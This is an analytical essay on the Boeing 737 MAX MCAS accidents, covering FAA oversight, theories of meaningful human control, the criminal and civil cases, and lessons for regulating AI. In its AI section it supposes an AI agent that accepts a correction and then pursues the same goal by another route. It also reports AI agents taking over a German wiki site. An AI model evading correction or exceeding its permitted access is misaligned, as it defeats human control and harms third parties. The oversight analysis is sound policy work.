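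The comparison is less convincing. It can show that Boeing's inspectors found ordinary defects about as well as the FAA's, but dangerous defects are rare. If Boeing built 42 MAX aircraft a month, it would have certified about 170 of them in its half of the eight months. If one aircraft in 1,000 left the assembly line with a fault as serious as the missing bolts, the chance of even one such aircraft among those 170 would be about 15 percent. The results would also look alike if both sets of inspectors tended to miss the same hidden faults.

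In late 2024, DOT OIG's *DOT Top Management Challenges (FY 2025)* (2024) listed the FAA's processes for identifying and resolving production issues among the things the agency needed to improve. The July decision relied on better inspection earlier in production, so it matters whether the FAA has improved those processes. Most of the public evidence for that improvement comes from the FAA itself.

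### Whether the conflict of interest remains

Supporters of the reforms can point out that the FAA approved MCAS without understanding it, and the law now requires Boeing to supply the missing information. The agency also seems to be using its powers. When it certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerting, the areas in which it had known too little about MCAS. The review took almost a decade, though Boeing spent part of that time on redesigns.

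The position of the authorized representatives, whom Boeing still pays, has changed less. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA had given managers fewer opportunities to interfere, but that they could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the rankings that decide who is laid off first.

A ban on interference also can't remove pressure that doesn't come from a particular supervisor. Larcker and Tayan's *Boeing 737 MAX* describes clocks counting down to the MAX's production deadlines in the conference rooms where Boeing held technical reviews. Engineers in those rooms would have known that a delay was costly without a manager telling them. The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Shepardson that his aim was not to soften the requirements on Boeing but "to be more collaborative in the decision-making process".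 Collaboration helps engineers share information early, but critics of the original certification thought the FAA and Boeing were already too close.

The later handling of the MAX's engine anti-ice system shows both the weakness of the reforms and some progress. The system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it if pilots left it on in dry air. In 2023 the FAA ordered pilots to limit its use in those conditions to five minutes. Boeing then asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 while temporarily allowing the same fault, so safety would again have depended on pilots remembering to turn the system off. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, weeks after the door plug blew out. The FAA approved the MAX 7 only with a redesigned system.

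The critics are right that the conflict of interest remains, but it is now less harmful because the FAA has a legal right to the kind of facts it lacked about MCAS. The agency still needs people with the time and knowledge to use them. Behm (2026), in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities*, told Congress that a third of the inspector posts were vacant in the FAA office that oversees United Airlines, and that staff shortages had led the agency to do remotely some inspections that normally require someone on site. Those shortages concern airline maintenance, not the office that oversees Boeing. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review asked in 2019 whether the Boeing office had enough experienced engineers, and those engineers now have the new disclosures to review as well.

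## Who had control and who was held responsible

In November 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. By late 2026, juries had awarded more than $100 million in total to the families of three people who died on that flight. No court had convicted Boeing or anyone who worked there of a crime, although the company had admitted in writing to conspiring to defraud the United States. Whether this outcome was fair depends partly on who could have controlled MCAS, and when.

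### Control, party by party

The parties compare as follows on the three requirements for control:

| Party | Knowledge of MCAS | Power to change or stop it | Time and skill to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's engineers, 2015–2017 | Knew it used one sensor and could activate repeatedly, but thought pilots would cope | Could propose a redesign | More than a year, with the right expertise |
| Boeing's programme leaders, 2016–2017 | Knew its purpose, but Teal did not know about the single sensor or repeated activations | Could order a redesign | A year before certification, with experts to ask |
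| Boeing's chief technical pilot | Knew about the low-speed version by November 2016 | Could inform the FAA, but not change the design | Four months before certification |
| FAA certification engineers | Had an out-of-date description | Could refuse approval | Years, but no obvious reason to look harder |
| FAA training group | Knew only the high-speed version | Could require simulator training | Years, but no obvious reason to look harder |
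| Leaders of Boeing and the FAA after the Lion Air crash | Knew that one bad sensor could trigger it repeatedly | The FAA could ground the fleet, and Boeing could advise airlines to stop flying | More than four months |
| Airlines | Very little before November 2018, then Boeing's instructions | Could add training or stop flying the MAX | Months, but they relied on Boeing for information |
| Repair firm and mechanics | None | Could only supply and fit a correct sensor | Enough for that task |
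| Lion Air crews | None | Could trim the stabilizer or cut power to its motor | Minutes, with several false alarms |
| Flight 302 crew | Boeing's written procedure | Could trim the stabilizer or cut power to its motor | Minutes, with no simulator practice |

The claim that nobody had adequate control of MCAS is roughly true of the pilots, who had the right switches but lacked the knowledge or practice to use them reliably.

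The claim is not true of Boeing in the year between the redesign and certification. As a company, Boeing knew about the single sensor and the ten-second simulator result, and it had the authority and the engineers to change the software. Even if this knowledge was scattered among employees who never put it together, Boeing could have carried out the same review of its safety work before certification that it did after the Lion Air crash. That review found the main gaps within about two months of the crash.

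After the Lion Air crash, even some individuals knew enough and had enough power to intervene. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, could have recommended a grounding in December 2018, as he did the following March.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) takes from earlier research on people and machines the rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. Ability includes having enough time to act, so a driver cannot really control an automated car that warns them only at the last second.

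The division of work on the MAX broke this rule in several places. In its safety assessment, Boeing made pilots responsible for stopping a false activation within seconds, which they could not reliably do. FAA engineers had the authority to approve MCAS but lacked the information to judge it. Teal was responsible for the whole design, but the engineers who worked on it reported to other managers.

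### Three decisions that could have gone differently

Another way to measure a party's control is to ask what would probably have happened if it had made one decision differently.

Boeing's engineers discussed a falsely high angle-of-attack reading on 22 June 2016. If they had then made MCAS ignore the two vanes when their readings differed by more than 10 degrees, the threshold for the AOA Disagree alert, it would have stayed off on both Lion Air flights and on flight 302. The readings differed by more than twice that on all three flights.

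The change would almost certainly have prevented both accidents. The crews would still have faced a stick shaker and unreliable airspeed, but pilots usually survive those, as Boeing's records of earlier cases show. Boeing would have had to write and test new software, and might have lost its Level B training.

If Boeing's chief technical pilot had told the FAA in November 2016 what he had learned in the simulator about the low-speed version of MCAS, the FAA's training group would probably have kept MCAS in its report. But this would have prevented a crash only if the group had required useful training, the airline had delivered it, and the crew had remembered it and applied it in time. If each of those four steps had a 70 percent chance of going right, an invented figure used for illustration, all four would go right about 24 percent of the time.

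Telling the FAA might also have led its certification engineers to reopen the safety assessment and ask about the sensor. That seems less likely, because the training group had separate managers, but it would have helped much more.

If the FAA had grounded the fleet in December 2018, it would have been too late to prevent the Lion Air crash, but MCAS could not have caused flight 302 to crash. Airlines would have had to do without about 280 aircraft, and Boeing would have had to stop or store new deliveries, until at least the following July.

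The FAA's figures did not clearly justify a grounding. They implied a little over a 2 percent chance of an accident before July, with about 190 deaths per accident, so a grounding would have saved four or five lives on average. If half of all crews failed to handle a false activation, as one of the first two had, the same calculation would give more than 200 lives saved. The case for a grounding therefore depended almost entirely on how much the FAA trusted pilots to follow the new procedure.

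A milder step would have been to stop deliveries. Boeing delivered the aircraft later used for flight 302 after the FAA issued its directive, so a halt could have kept that aircraft out of service. But a bird could still have hit the vane of another MAX that was already flying.

Boeing had the most control by this measure. A different decision in 2016 could have prevented both accidents without relying on anyone else to act well. The FAA could have prevented the second accident on its own, but at a high and immediate cost. The technical pilot could have made the accidents less likely, but preventing them would still have depended on several other people.

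### Whether MCAS was under meaningful human control

An influential theory of control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over such weapons, but nobody had defined the phrase precisely enough for an engineer to use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to define it that precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They pointed out that having a person "in the loop" isn't enough, because someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on affects what the machine does but may have no idea whether it should be doing it.

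Their starting point was an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is genuinely their own. An agoraphobic person may see a good reason to go outside and rescue someone but be unable to act on it, so the process does not respond to reasons well enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. They arrived at two conditions, both of them necessary:

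- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do. The same person must be able to see that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

#### Tracking

The term comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change if the facts changed. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software trained to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well, but researchers then realised that it was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

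MCAS had a similar weakness. It responded to the vane's reading, which matched the real angle of attack only while the vane worked.

MCAS also failed to respond to what the pilots wanted. They were trying to climb, but it kept lowering the nose even as they pulled back on the column. The theory still allows a system to override its operator if it follows the relevant reasons of someone else, such as its designers or lawmakers. Boeing had good grounds for making MCAS work while the pilot was pulling back, but it wanted the software to act near a stall. Neither aircraft was near a stall when MCAS first activated, so on the accident flights the software was not following its designers' reasons either.

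By the industry's own standard, the original MCAS failed the tracking condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that no machine responds correctly every time, and they leave the required reliability to be decided for each use. The FAA's December 2018 estimate implied an accident rate about 26 times the usual limit for a catastrophic failure, even with its optimistic assumption about pilots.

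#### Tracing

It is harder to decide whether MCAS met the tracing condition. Teal approved the redesign without knowing its main weaknesses. Some engineers knew about them but expected pilots to deal with the consequences. The pilots, who were supposed to be the last safeguard, had not heard of the software.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap in the military, where nobody both understands a weapon system and feels responsible for it. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for how commanders use it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do, and each group relies on the other.

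But the condition also covers a person who is "in the position to understand". Probably nobody at Boeing meets it if it requires having actually understood MCAS and accepted responsibility for it. Teal meets it if being able to understand is enough, because he could have asked his engineers how many sensors MCAS used. This broader reading seems better for judging blame, since otherwise a manager could escape responsibility by not asking. It is less useful for preventing accidents. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to stop a bad outcome beforehand, and nobody at Boeing stopped these accidents.

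The theory is clearer about the pilots. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that pilots should check beforehand that an aircraft will let them do their duty. Pilots have to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics for this check, and responsibility may trace back to any of those people who failed. Designers must not make the check impossible or unduly difficult. Boeing asked the FAA to take MCAS out of the manual, so even a conscientious pilot could not have learned about it there.

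The theory also calls for evidence that people can do what a design requires of them. Boeing's evidence included a simulator test in which one of two pilots reacted too slowly.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a practical requirement to tracing. Anyone investigating a system's actions should be able to identify the human decisions behind them, so designers need to keep a record of those decisions. Boeing's reasoning about repeated activations survived only in an email, which falls short of this requirement.

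### Many hands, crumple zones and failures of control

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands". When many officials contribute to a decision, it is difficult, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. MCAS fits this description well, because no single person made all the decisions about its purpose, sensor, severity rating and place in the manual.

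Thompson held that individuals remain responsible for what they contributed, unless they have a good excuse such as ignorance or compulsion. Ignorance is a poor excuse if the person should have known better. He rejected both automatically blaming whoever is in charge and blaming only the organisation as a whole.

This approach suits the Boeing case because many of the contributions are on record. Engineers dismissed the danger of a false reading at a meeting on a known date. An authorized representative accepted a plan to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of speed trim. Teal's ignorance only partly excuses him, because he approved software that could move the stabilizer about four times as far as before, which was reason enough to ask what would happen if its sensor failed.

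*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) is about blame that falls on the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. News reports blamed human error, and one report mentioned poor control room design only at the end.

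Boeing's early response to the crash of flight 302 fits Elish's account. According to AviationPros' *Boeing accepts sole responsibility for 737 MAX crashes*, Muilenburg publicly put some of the blame on the crew in 2019, and Boeing officials privately suggested the same to American pilots' groups. The company retracted this in a 2021 court filing.

Elish writes that the Three Mile Island operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse, so her idea of a moral crumple zone is compatible with the American and French finding that the crew of flight 302 made serious mistakes. The pilots would be a moral crumple zone only if those mistakes drew attention away from people with more control over MCAS. The mistakes did so for a time, at least in what Boeing told the public.

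In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), MIT engineer Nancy Leveson analyzes accidents in terms of control rather than blame. She treats an accident as a failure to enforce a safety constraint. Whoever or whatever enforces the constraint needs a goal, a way to act, an accurate model of the system and feedback to keep that model up to date. For the MAX, one such constraint would be that a single false reading must never move the stabilizer further than the elevators can counteract.

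On this view, much the same failure occurred at several levels. FAA engineers had a model of MCAS that predated its redesign. The pilots' model of the aircraft did not include MCAS, and the software received angle-of-attack data from only one vane. Feedback existed but did not correct these models. The ten-second simulator result stayed in Boeing's internal documents, and Bahrami described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off".

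Leveson's analysis best explains how so many people could follow their procedures while the aircraft remained dangerous. It is a poor guide to responsibility, and she did not intend it as one, because she thinks the search for blame gets in the way of learning. An FAA engineer with an out-of-date model is equally unable to control the hazard whether Boeing forgot to send the update or deliberately held it back, but the two cases differ greatly in moral and legal terms. Thompson's approach is better for judging responsibility because it requires looking at what each person knew and did.

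### Whether "distributed" dilutes Boeing's blame

Calling the accidents a failure of distributed control may make Boeing look less guilty than it was. Boeing designed MCAS to rely on a single sensor, extended it to low speeds and underestimated how dangerous its failures could be. Boeing could have corrected all of this, while the FAA, the airlines and the pilots depended on Boeing for what they knew about the system.

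Boeing was also responsible for much of what the FAA, pilots and airlines did not know. It did not give the FAA's certification engineers documents describing the redesign, it had MCAS removed from the pilots' manual, and it discouraged airlines from adding simulator training. According to a Miami University Libraries summary of news coverage, Ethiopian Airlines seemed to foresee that its pilots would be confused if the software failed, and Boeing chose not to provide the guidance the airline wanted. Saying that these parties shared control with Boeing could wrongly suggest that they all had the facts and were all careless.

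*Employee Grievance Redressal and Corporate Ethics* accuses Muilenburg and other senior officials of ignoring complaints from inside the company. One of its main examples is Ed Pierson, a former Boeing factory manager, whose warnings were mostly about production. His experience is evidence of how Boeing treated bad news, but it doesn't show that the company's leaders knew MCAS was dangerous.

Boeing's own statements seem to support the objection. In the 2021 filing, Boeing admitted that it had produced an aircraft with an unsafe condition and stated that it did not blame "any other person or entity". The agreement also ended the claims against the makers of the sensor and the software.

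The terms of the settlement weaken this admission as evidence. They excluded punitive damages and further inquiry into Boeing's conduct, which gave the company a strong reason to accept liability whatever the full truth was. The agreement also covered only flight 302. On the Lion Air flight, a repair firm had probably miscalibrated the sensor and a mechanic had probably failed to test it properly.

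Most of the objection is right, but it does not show that control was well divided. One party's blame does not reduce another's. If a driver speeds through a railway crossing where the operator has left the warning lights broken, the operator's negligence does not make the driver any less reckless. Similarly, the FAA's failure to understand MCAS adds to the failures but does not reduce Boeing's blame.

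Badly divided control also helps to explain how Boeing's errors got through. The FAA relied on Boeing to point out what was new, and the safety assessment relied on pilots to correct what Boeing had missed. Boeing would have found it harder to get MCAS certified if another party had been able to find those errors independently. The FAA can't blame its decisions after November 2018 mainly on missing information.

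*Repentance as Rebuke*, a paper about an FAA safety engineer, argues that if engineers need moral courage "simply to do their job", the system has failed, and front-line heroism cannot reliably repair it. Punishing Boeing would have given its managers a reason to behave better, but an FAA engineer would still have needed an accurate description of the software.

### The criminal case

The criminal case dealt with a small part of this history. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers Texas, records that the charge rested on an allegation that two Boeing employees had intentionally misled the FAA about MCAS. The case developed as follows:

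- **January 2021.** The Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States. On the same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which it would not pursue the charge if Boeing kept certain promises. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts in the charge.
- **March 2022.** A jury acquitted Forkner, the only individual whom the department prosecuted over MCAS.
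- **May 2024.** The department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to put in place an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud.
- **July to December 2024.** Boeing agreed to plead guilty. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of an independent monitor.
- **May 2025.** The two sides signed a non-prosecution agreement, dated 29 May on the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Boeing Company* page. The Fifth Circuit put Boeing's payments at $1.1 billion. Boeing could choose its own compliance consultant instead of accepting a monitor.
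- **November 2025.** O'Connor granted the department's request to dismiss the charge.
- **March to May 2026.** The Fifth Circuit denied the families' petitions against the dismissal and then refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026), in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, reported.

O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with the objecting families that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". But under binding precedent, a judge can refuse prosecutors' request to dismiss a charge only if they have acted in bad faith, given no adequate reasons or neglected the victims' legal rights. He could not refuse just because he thought their decision was wrong.

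### The civil cases

Under the 2021 agreement, the families of flight 302's victims could seek compensation in Illinois through mediation or a trial. All but two families signed. In return, they gave up punitive damages and the chance to question Boeing's executives further about who was at fault. Juries would hear no evidence about fault. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader, whose niece's daughter Samya Stumo died in the crash, objected that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensation, whereas Boeing would have had to pay punitive damages itself.

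Boeing settled nearly all the claims confidentially, but a few reached a jury:

- **Shikha Garg, November 2025.** The jury awarded more than $28 million, or about $35.8 million with interest, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim’s Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025).
- **Samya Stumo, May 2026.** The jury awarded $49.5 million. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million to family of 737* (2026) gives the breakdown as $21 million for what she went through on the flight, $16.5 million for the loss of her companionship and $12 million for her family's grief.
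- **Michael Ryan, August 2026.** The jury awarded $29 million, as RTHK's *US$29mn awarded to family of Boeing 737 MAX victim* (2026) reported.

Stumo's family had not signed the 2021 agreement. A court had dismissed their claims for punitive damages against Boeing's executives and suppliers, and after the verdict the family's lawyers indicated they would appeal.

Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, also led the families' challenge to the criminal settlement. She told Echo Live (*Naoise Connolly Ryan feels 'vindicated' following €25m Boeing payout over husband's death*) that she would never have brought the civil case if the criminal courts had delivered justice. She valued hearing Boeing accept full responsibility in a public courtroom.

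### A responsibility gap or a failure to enforce

A responsibility gap exists when a system causes harm and nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Either the law left such a gap after the MAX accidents, in which case better enforcement would not have helped, or prosecutors chose not to use the law they had.

Boeing as a company had control and was held responsible. It accepted civil liability for flight 302, and its chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession covering every element of the criminal charge. The Department of Justice defended the 2025 agreement by arguing that it secured the maximum fine and more money for the families, and ended a case the department might lose. The department cited Forkner's acquittal as evidence of that risk. Some families supported the agreement.

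O'Connor called the claim about risk "unserious", and he seems to have been right. Forkner's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for wider failures in Boeing's corporate culture. A jury could accept that defence and still convict Boeing, especially after seeing a signed confession.

The families had little power to force a trial. In 2023 O'Connor's court found that the department had violated their right to be consulted before the first agreement, but gave them no remedy. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026), a lawyer for the families complained that the Fifth Circuit had called their challenge premature in 2023 and then too late in 2026. The court explained that Boeing's breach had ended the first agreement, so there was nothing left to set aside. This reasoning is legally coherent, but it means that Boeing's own misconduct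 helped protect the agreement from review.

Criminal law may have been poorly suited to judging the design itself. The charge concerned what Boeing employees told the FAA, not the design's reliance on a single sensor or its assumptions about pilots, so the Fifth Circuit attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS. But the crew of flight 302 crashed even though they had received written instructions about the fault. A conviction would have punished the deception without deciding whether the design was criminally negligent.

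For individuals, there may have been a gap in responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity, and that holding people responsible without these is unfair and hard to sustain in court. It would be hard to prove that the managers who approved the redesign or the engineers who worked on it intended to deceive anyone or knew that people would die.

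It is hard to tell how large that gap was, because the guilty plea and the trial never happened and most families had agreed in 2021 to stop gathering evidence about fault. Executives who might have testified about what they knew did not have to do so in those cases. Prosecutors can still revive the charge against Boeing if the company breaks the 2025 agreement.

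## Which lessons apply to the oversight of AI

Most writers who apply the 737 MAX accidents to artificial intelligence (AI) argue from them that developers should not judge the safety of their own products. The accidents partly support that argument. They also support narrower lessons that apply no matter who judges safety. These lessons come from three Boeing decisions: it relied on pilots' reactions it had barely tested, kept its old severity ratings when it made MCAS more powerful, and had MCAS left out of the pilots' manual.

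### Self-certification and delegation

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the MAX, the Three Mile Island accident and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Normalization of deviance is the process by which people come to accept a breach of safety norms because nothing has yet gone wrong. The paper names four causes: pressure to produce, false confidence from past success, internal divisions that keep information from the people who need it, and regulators who become too close to the industry. It argues that all four are present in AI development. It also compares AI companies' safety policies to self-certification on the MAX, because each company writes, applies and enforces its own.

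This theory fits the FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash better than Boeing's design work. NASA's engineers had repeatedly seen damaged booster seals before Challenger broke apart. Boeing had no series of near misses to get used to, since the first known false MCAS activation in airline service came the night before the Lion Air crash. Barkett and colleagues also write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them. But the emails of June 2016 suggest that the engineers considered a false sensor reading and thought it was a small problem. Protection and a way around managers help engineers whose warnings are ignored, but engineers who are wrong need someone else to check their reasoning.

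*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) also warns against self-certification, but it calls commercial aviation's safety record exceptional and credits several overlapping safeguards, including approval of new design elements before use, tests with real pilots and mandatory accident reports. The industry built that record while company employees did much of the FAA's certification work, which supports the view that delegation can be safe if the regulator supervises it well. The record doesn't prove that delegation helped, because engines, training and air traffic control improved over the same decades. Doing without delegation slows approval, though. Broderick reports in *How The Boeing 737 MAX Crashes Derailed A Century Of Delegation* that new aviation products now take longer than ever to approve, partly because of the extra FAA scrutiny that the 2020 act requires.

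Boeing's authorized representatives applied the FAA's rules, and the FAA could refuse to certify an aircraft or take back work it had delegated to the company. No US regulator has to approve an AI model, so a company that tests its own model against its own policy is not doing a regulator's work. Aviation's record is therefore evidence for supervised delegation, but it is weak evidence for the self-assessment most AI companies now do.

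### What the new AI laws require

Several US states and the European Union have begun to regulate AI developers. The state laws cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, and place the heaviest duties on the largest companies. California and New York both set that threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

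| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Outside assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None required |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar to California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
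| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone most of these rules to December 2027 | Design for human oversight, give instructions to the organisations using the system, reassess after a substantial modification | Self-assessment for most listed uses, an outside body for some biometric systems |

The EU's self-assessment is closer to aviation than the Californian system is, because legislators set the requirements that the company checks itself against. But unlike Boeing's representatives, the company does not act on a regulator's behalf, and for most listed uses nobody outside the company has to approve the system before it goes on sale.

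Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits of AI companies. How much the auditors find will depend on the information they can access. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. They treat the first, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The second level would give auditors more confidential information and make them less dependent on the company's own statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. The FAA's experience supports the emphasis on access, because its engineers reviewed documents from Boeing that described an older version of MCAS. Even a completely independent auditor could end up reviewing an outdated description of an AI system if it read only what the company chose to supply.

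### Testing whether people can intervene

Boeing's safety assessment relied on a pilot to stop a false MCAS activation within seconds, although in a test of a comparable failure, one of two pilots took more than ten seconds. Many AI products also rely on a person to check the output or approve an action before it takes effect. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, resist the tendency to over-trust them and stop them. The Act does not specify how often these people must succeed.

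The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. The FAA assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to a false activation. To support that figure with 95 percent confidence, about 300 crews in a row would have had to respond correctly, since a 99 percent success rate would produce 298 straight successes only about 5 percent of the time. Full flight simulators are scarce, so a test of that size would have been expensive. An AI developer could run one cheaply by planting known errors in the work that reviewers check and counting how many they catch. The reviewers should be as busy and as poorly informed as they normally are, unlike the pilots in Boeing's simulator tests, who did not face the alarms that a bad sensor sets off.

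*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) treats MCAS as software that was out of line with human intentions, and concludes that people should be able to intervene in an AI system "without resistance". The MAX accidents suggest a stricter requirement, that an intervention should also stay in effect. Pilots could interrupt MCAS at any moment with a thumb switch, but it started again five seconds after they let go. Similarly, an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser) might accept a correction and then attempt the same thing by another route, so that a supervisor could stop each attempt and still not control the agent.

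Human oversight can also be a continuing job. In an air traffic control example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) has experienced controllers constantly test the AI's performance and look for errors that recur across sectors, while engineers connect operations with development. This arrangement would suit a system whose behaviour changes over time.

This lesson applies directly to any AI system whose developer counts a human check as a safeguard. It is less useful where agents are too fast or too numerous for anyone to follow. Boeing's later fix is a better model for those cases, because software now compares the two sensors and the pilot no longer has to catch the error.

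### Reassessing a system that gains power

Boeing made MCAS more powerful in 2016, but its safety documents still gave the old limits. Brundage and colleagues think an accurate AI audit could similarly become misleading within days or weeks. To prevent this, they want every audit finding to have conditions attached and to lapse automatically if any of them stops being true. They combine this with periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

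Reviewing every change to an AI model in full would be impractical. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) proposes sorting these changes in a similar way to aircraft modifications, where a minor change needs little or no review and a major one needs a full evaluation. An aircraft modification is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics such as weight, strength, reliability or how the aircraft operates.

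The FAA's guidance did not treat new software as a substantial change, and nobody reassessed the existing sensors that MCAS relied on. Both problems have close equivalents in AI. A developer can make a model far more powerful without retraining it by giving it access to the internet, permission to run commands or more time to work. An existing filter that once stopped embarrassing answers may become the only safeguard against a cyberattack.

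Oversight tiers would therefore work for AI only if they depended on what the system can now do, including with new tools, rather than on how much of the model had changed. Existing laws partly do this. SB 53 requires a new public report when a developer releases a substantially modified frontier model. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, but changes that the provider planned for in the original assessment generally don't count. That exception is sensible for routine updates, but it would be risky if a company could describe its plans as loosely as Boeing described MCAS.

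### Protecting assessors whom the developer employs

Since 2020 the law has given Boeing's authorized representatives some protection against pressure from managers. Safety researchers at AI companies may do similar work, but they don't legally represent a regulator, and their employer decides what happens to their findings.

In 2026, a group of AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took over a German wiki site. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which doesn't fully answer the accusation. Anonymous accounts are hard to check, so the case doesn't establish that anyone suppressed a warning.

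SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing serious risks if they report a breach of the act or a substantial danger that could lead to a catastrophe. An employee who wanted to report agents damaging a small website might not be protected. Barkett and colleagues propose a broader system in which companies would have to record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it up through a separate chain of managers. They also want an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one pilots use.

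A rule requiring written answers to safety questions might have helped at Boeing, even though nobody there was trying to blow the whistle. In 2015 an engineer asked about the failure of a single sensor, and an adequate written reply would have required somebody to analyse that failure. But whistleblower protection is only useful if the person receiving the report can understand it and has the authority to act on it. An AI company can protect its employees itself, but they also need a competent outside body to report to, and most AI regulators are not yet equipped for that role.

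### Telling operators what the system can do

Boeing could have told pilots the essential facts about MCAS in a short paragraph. The closest AI equivalents to such a paragraph are the documents that developers publish about new models and the instructions that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Those instructions must cover the system's purpose, its limits and the measures for human oversight. Developers of general-purpose models must separately give technical information to companies that build products on their models.

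These duties assume that the developer knows what its system can do. Boeing knew that MCAS could activate repeatedly, and it could have disclosed everything it withheld without doing new research. AI developers often learn about an ability only after release, or when something goes wrong. The lesson therefore applies fully only to dangers a developer has already found. For dangers found later, the better precedent is the notice Boeing sent airlines after the Lion Air crash, provided the AI developer's notice names the system and explains it properly.

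Who counts as an operator also matters. A company that uses an AI agent in its accounts department can read a manual and train its staff, much as an airline can. A member of the public using a chatbot probably won't read one. The owner of a website that an agent visits has no relationship with the developer and may not know the agent exists, so no manual would reach them, and they need a warning when something happens.

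### Making someone answerable for the whole function

Michael Teal approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor, and the engineers who did know reported to other managers. Responsibility for an AI system can be divided even further. One company trains the model, another builds a product on it, a third uses the product, and different teams within each company handle testing, security and monitoring.

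The EU AI Act partly addresses divided responsibility by making one organisation, the provider, answerable for a high-risk system's compliance. A company that substantially modifies such a system, or gives a general-purpose system a high-risk use, takes over as provider. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Within the provider, however, there could still be nobody responsible for a function as a whole, as happened with MCAS at Boeing.

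Somebody could usefully answer for one use of a general-purpose model, such as a set of agents that a company runs on the open internet during training, but nobody could do so for everything the model might do. That person would need to know which safeguards were switched off, what the agents could reach and who was watching them, and would need the authority to change any of it. Without that authority, they would only have been chosen in advance to take the blame, and a junior engineer could end up in the same position as Boeing's pilots.

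### Halting use after an incident

The FAA waited for evidence of danger before it grounded the MAX, while other regulators acted because they lacked evidence of safety. Barkett and colleagues want AI companies to follow the other regulators' approach. Companies would release a system more widely only with positive evidence of safety, and the people who could halt it would not report to those responsible for releasing it.

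Under the EU AI Act, a provider that finds its high-risk system doesn't comply must correct, withdraw or disable it, and an organisation using such a system must suspend use if it sees a serious risk. National authorities can also order a system off the market. California's SB 53 relies on reports and fines of up to $1 million per violation, and gives the state no specific power to suspend a model. A Californian regulator in the FAA's position in December 2018 could therefore learn that a model was dangerous and still be unable to suspend it.

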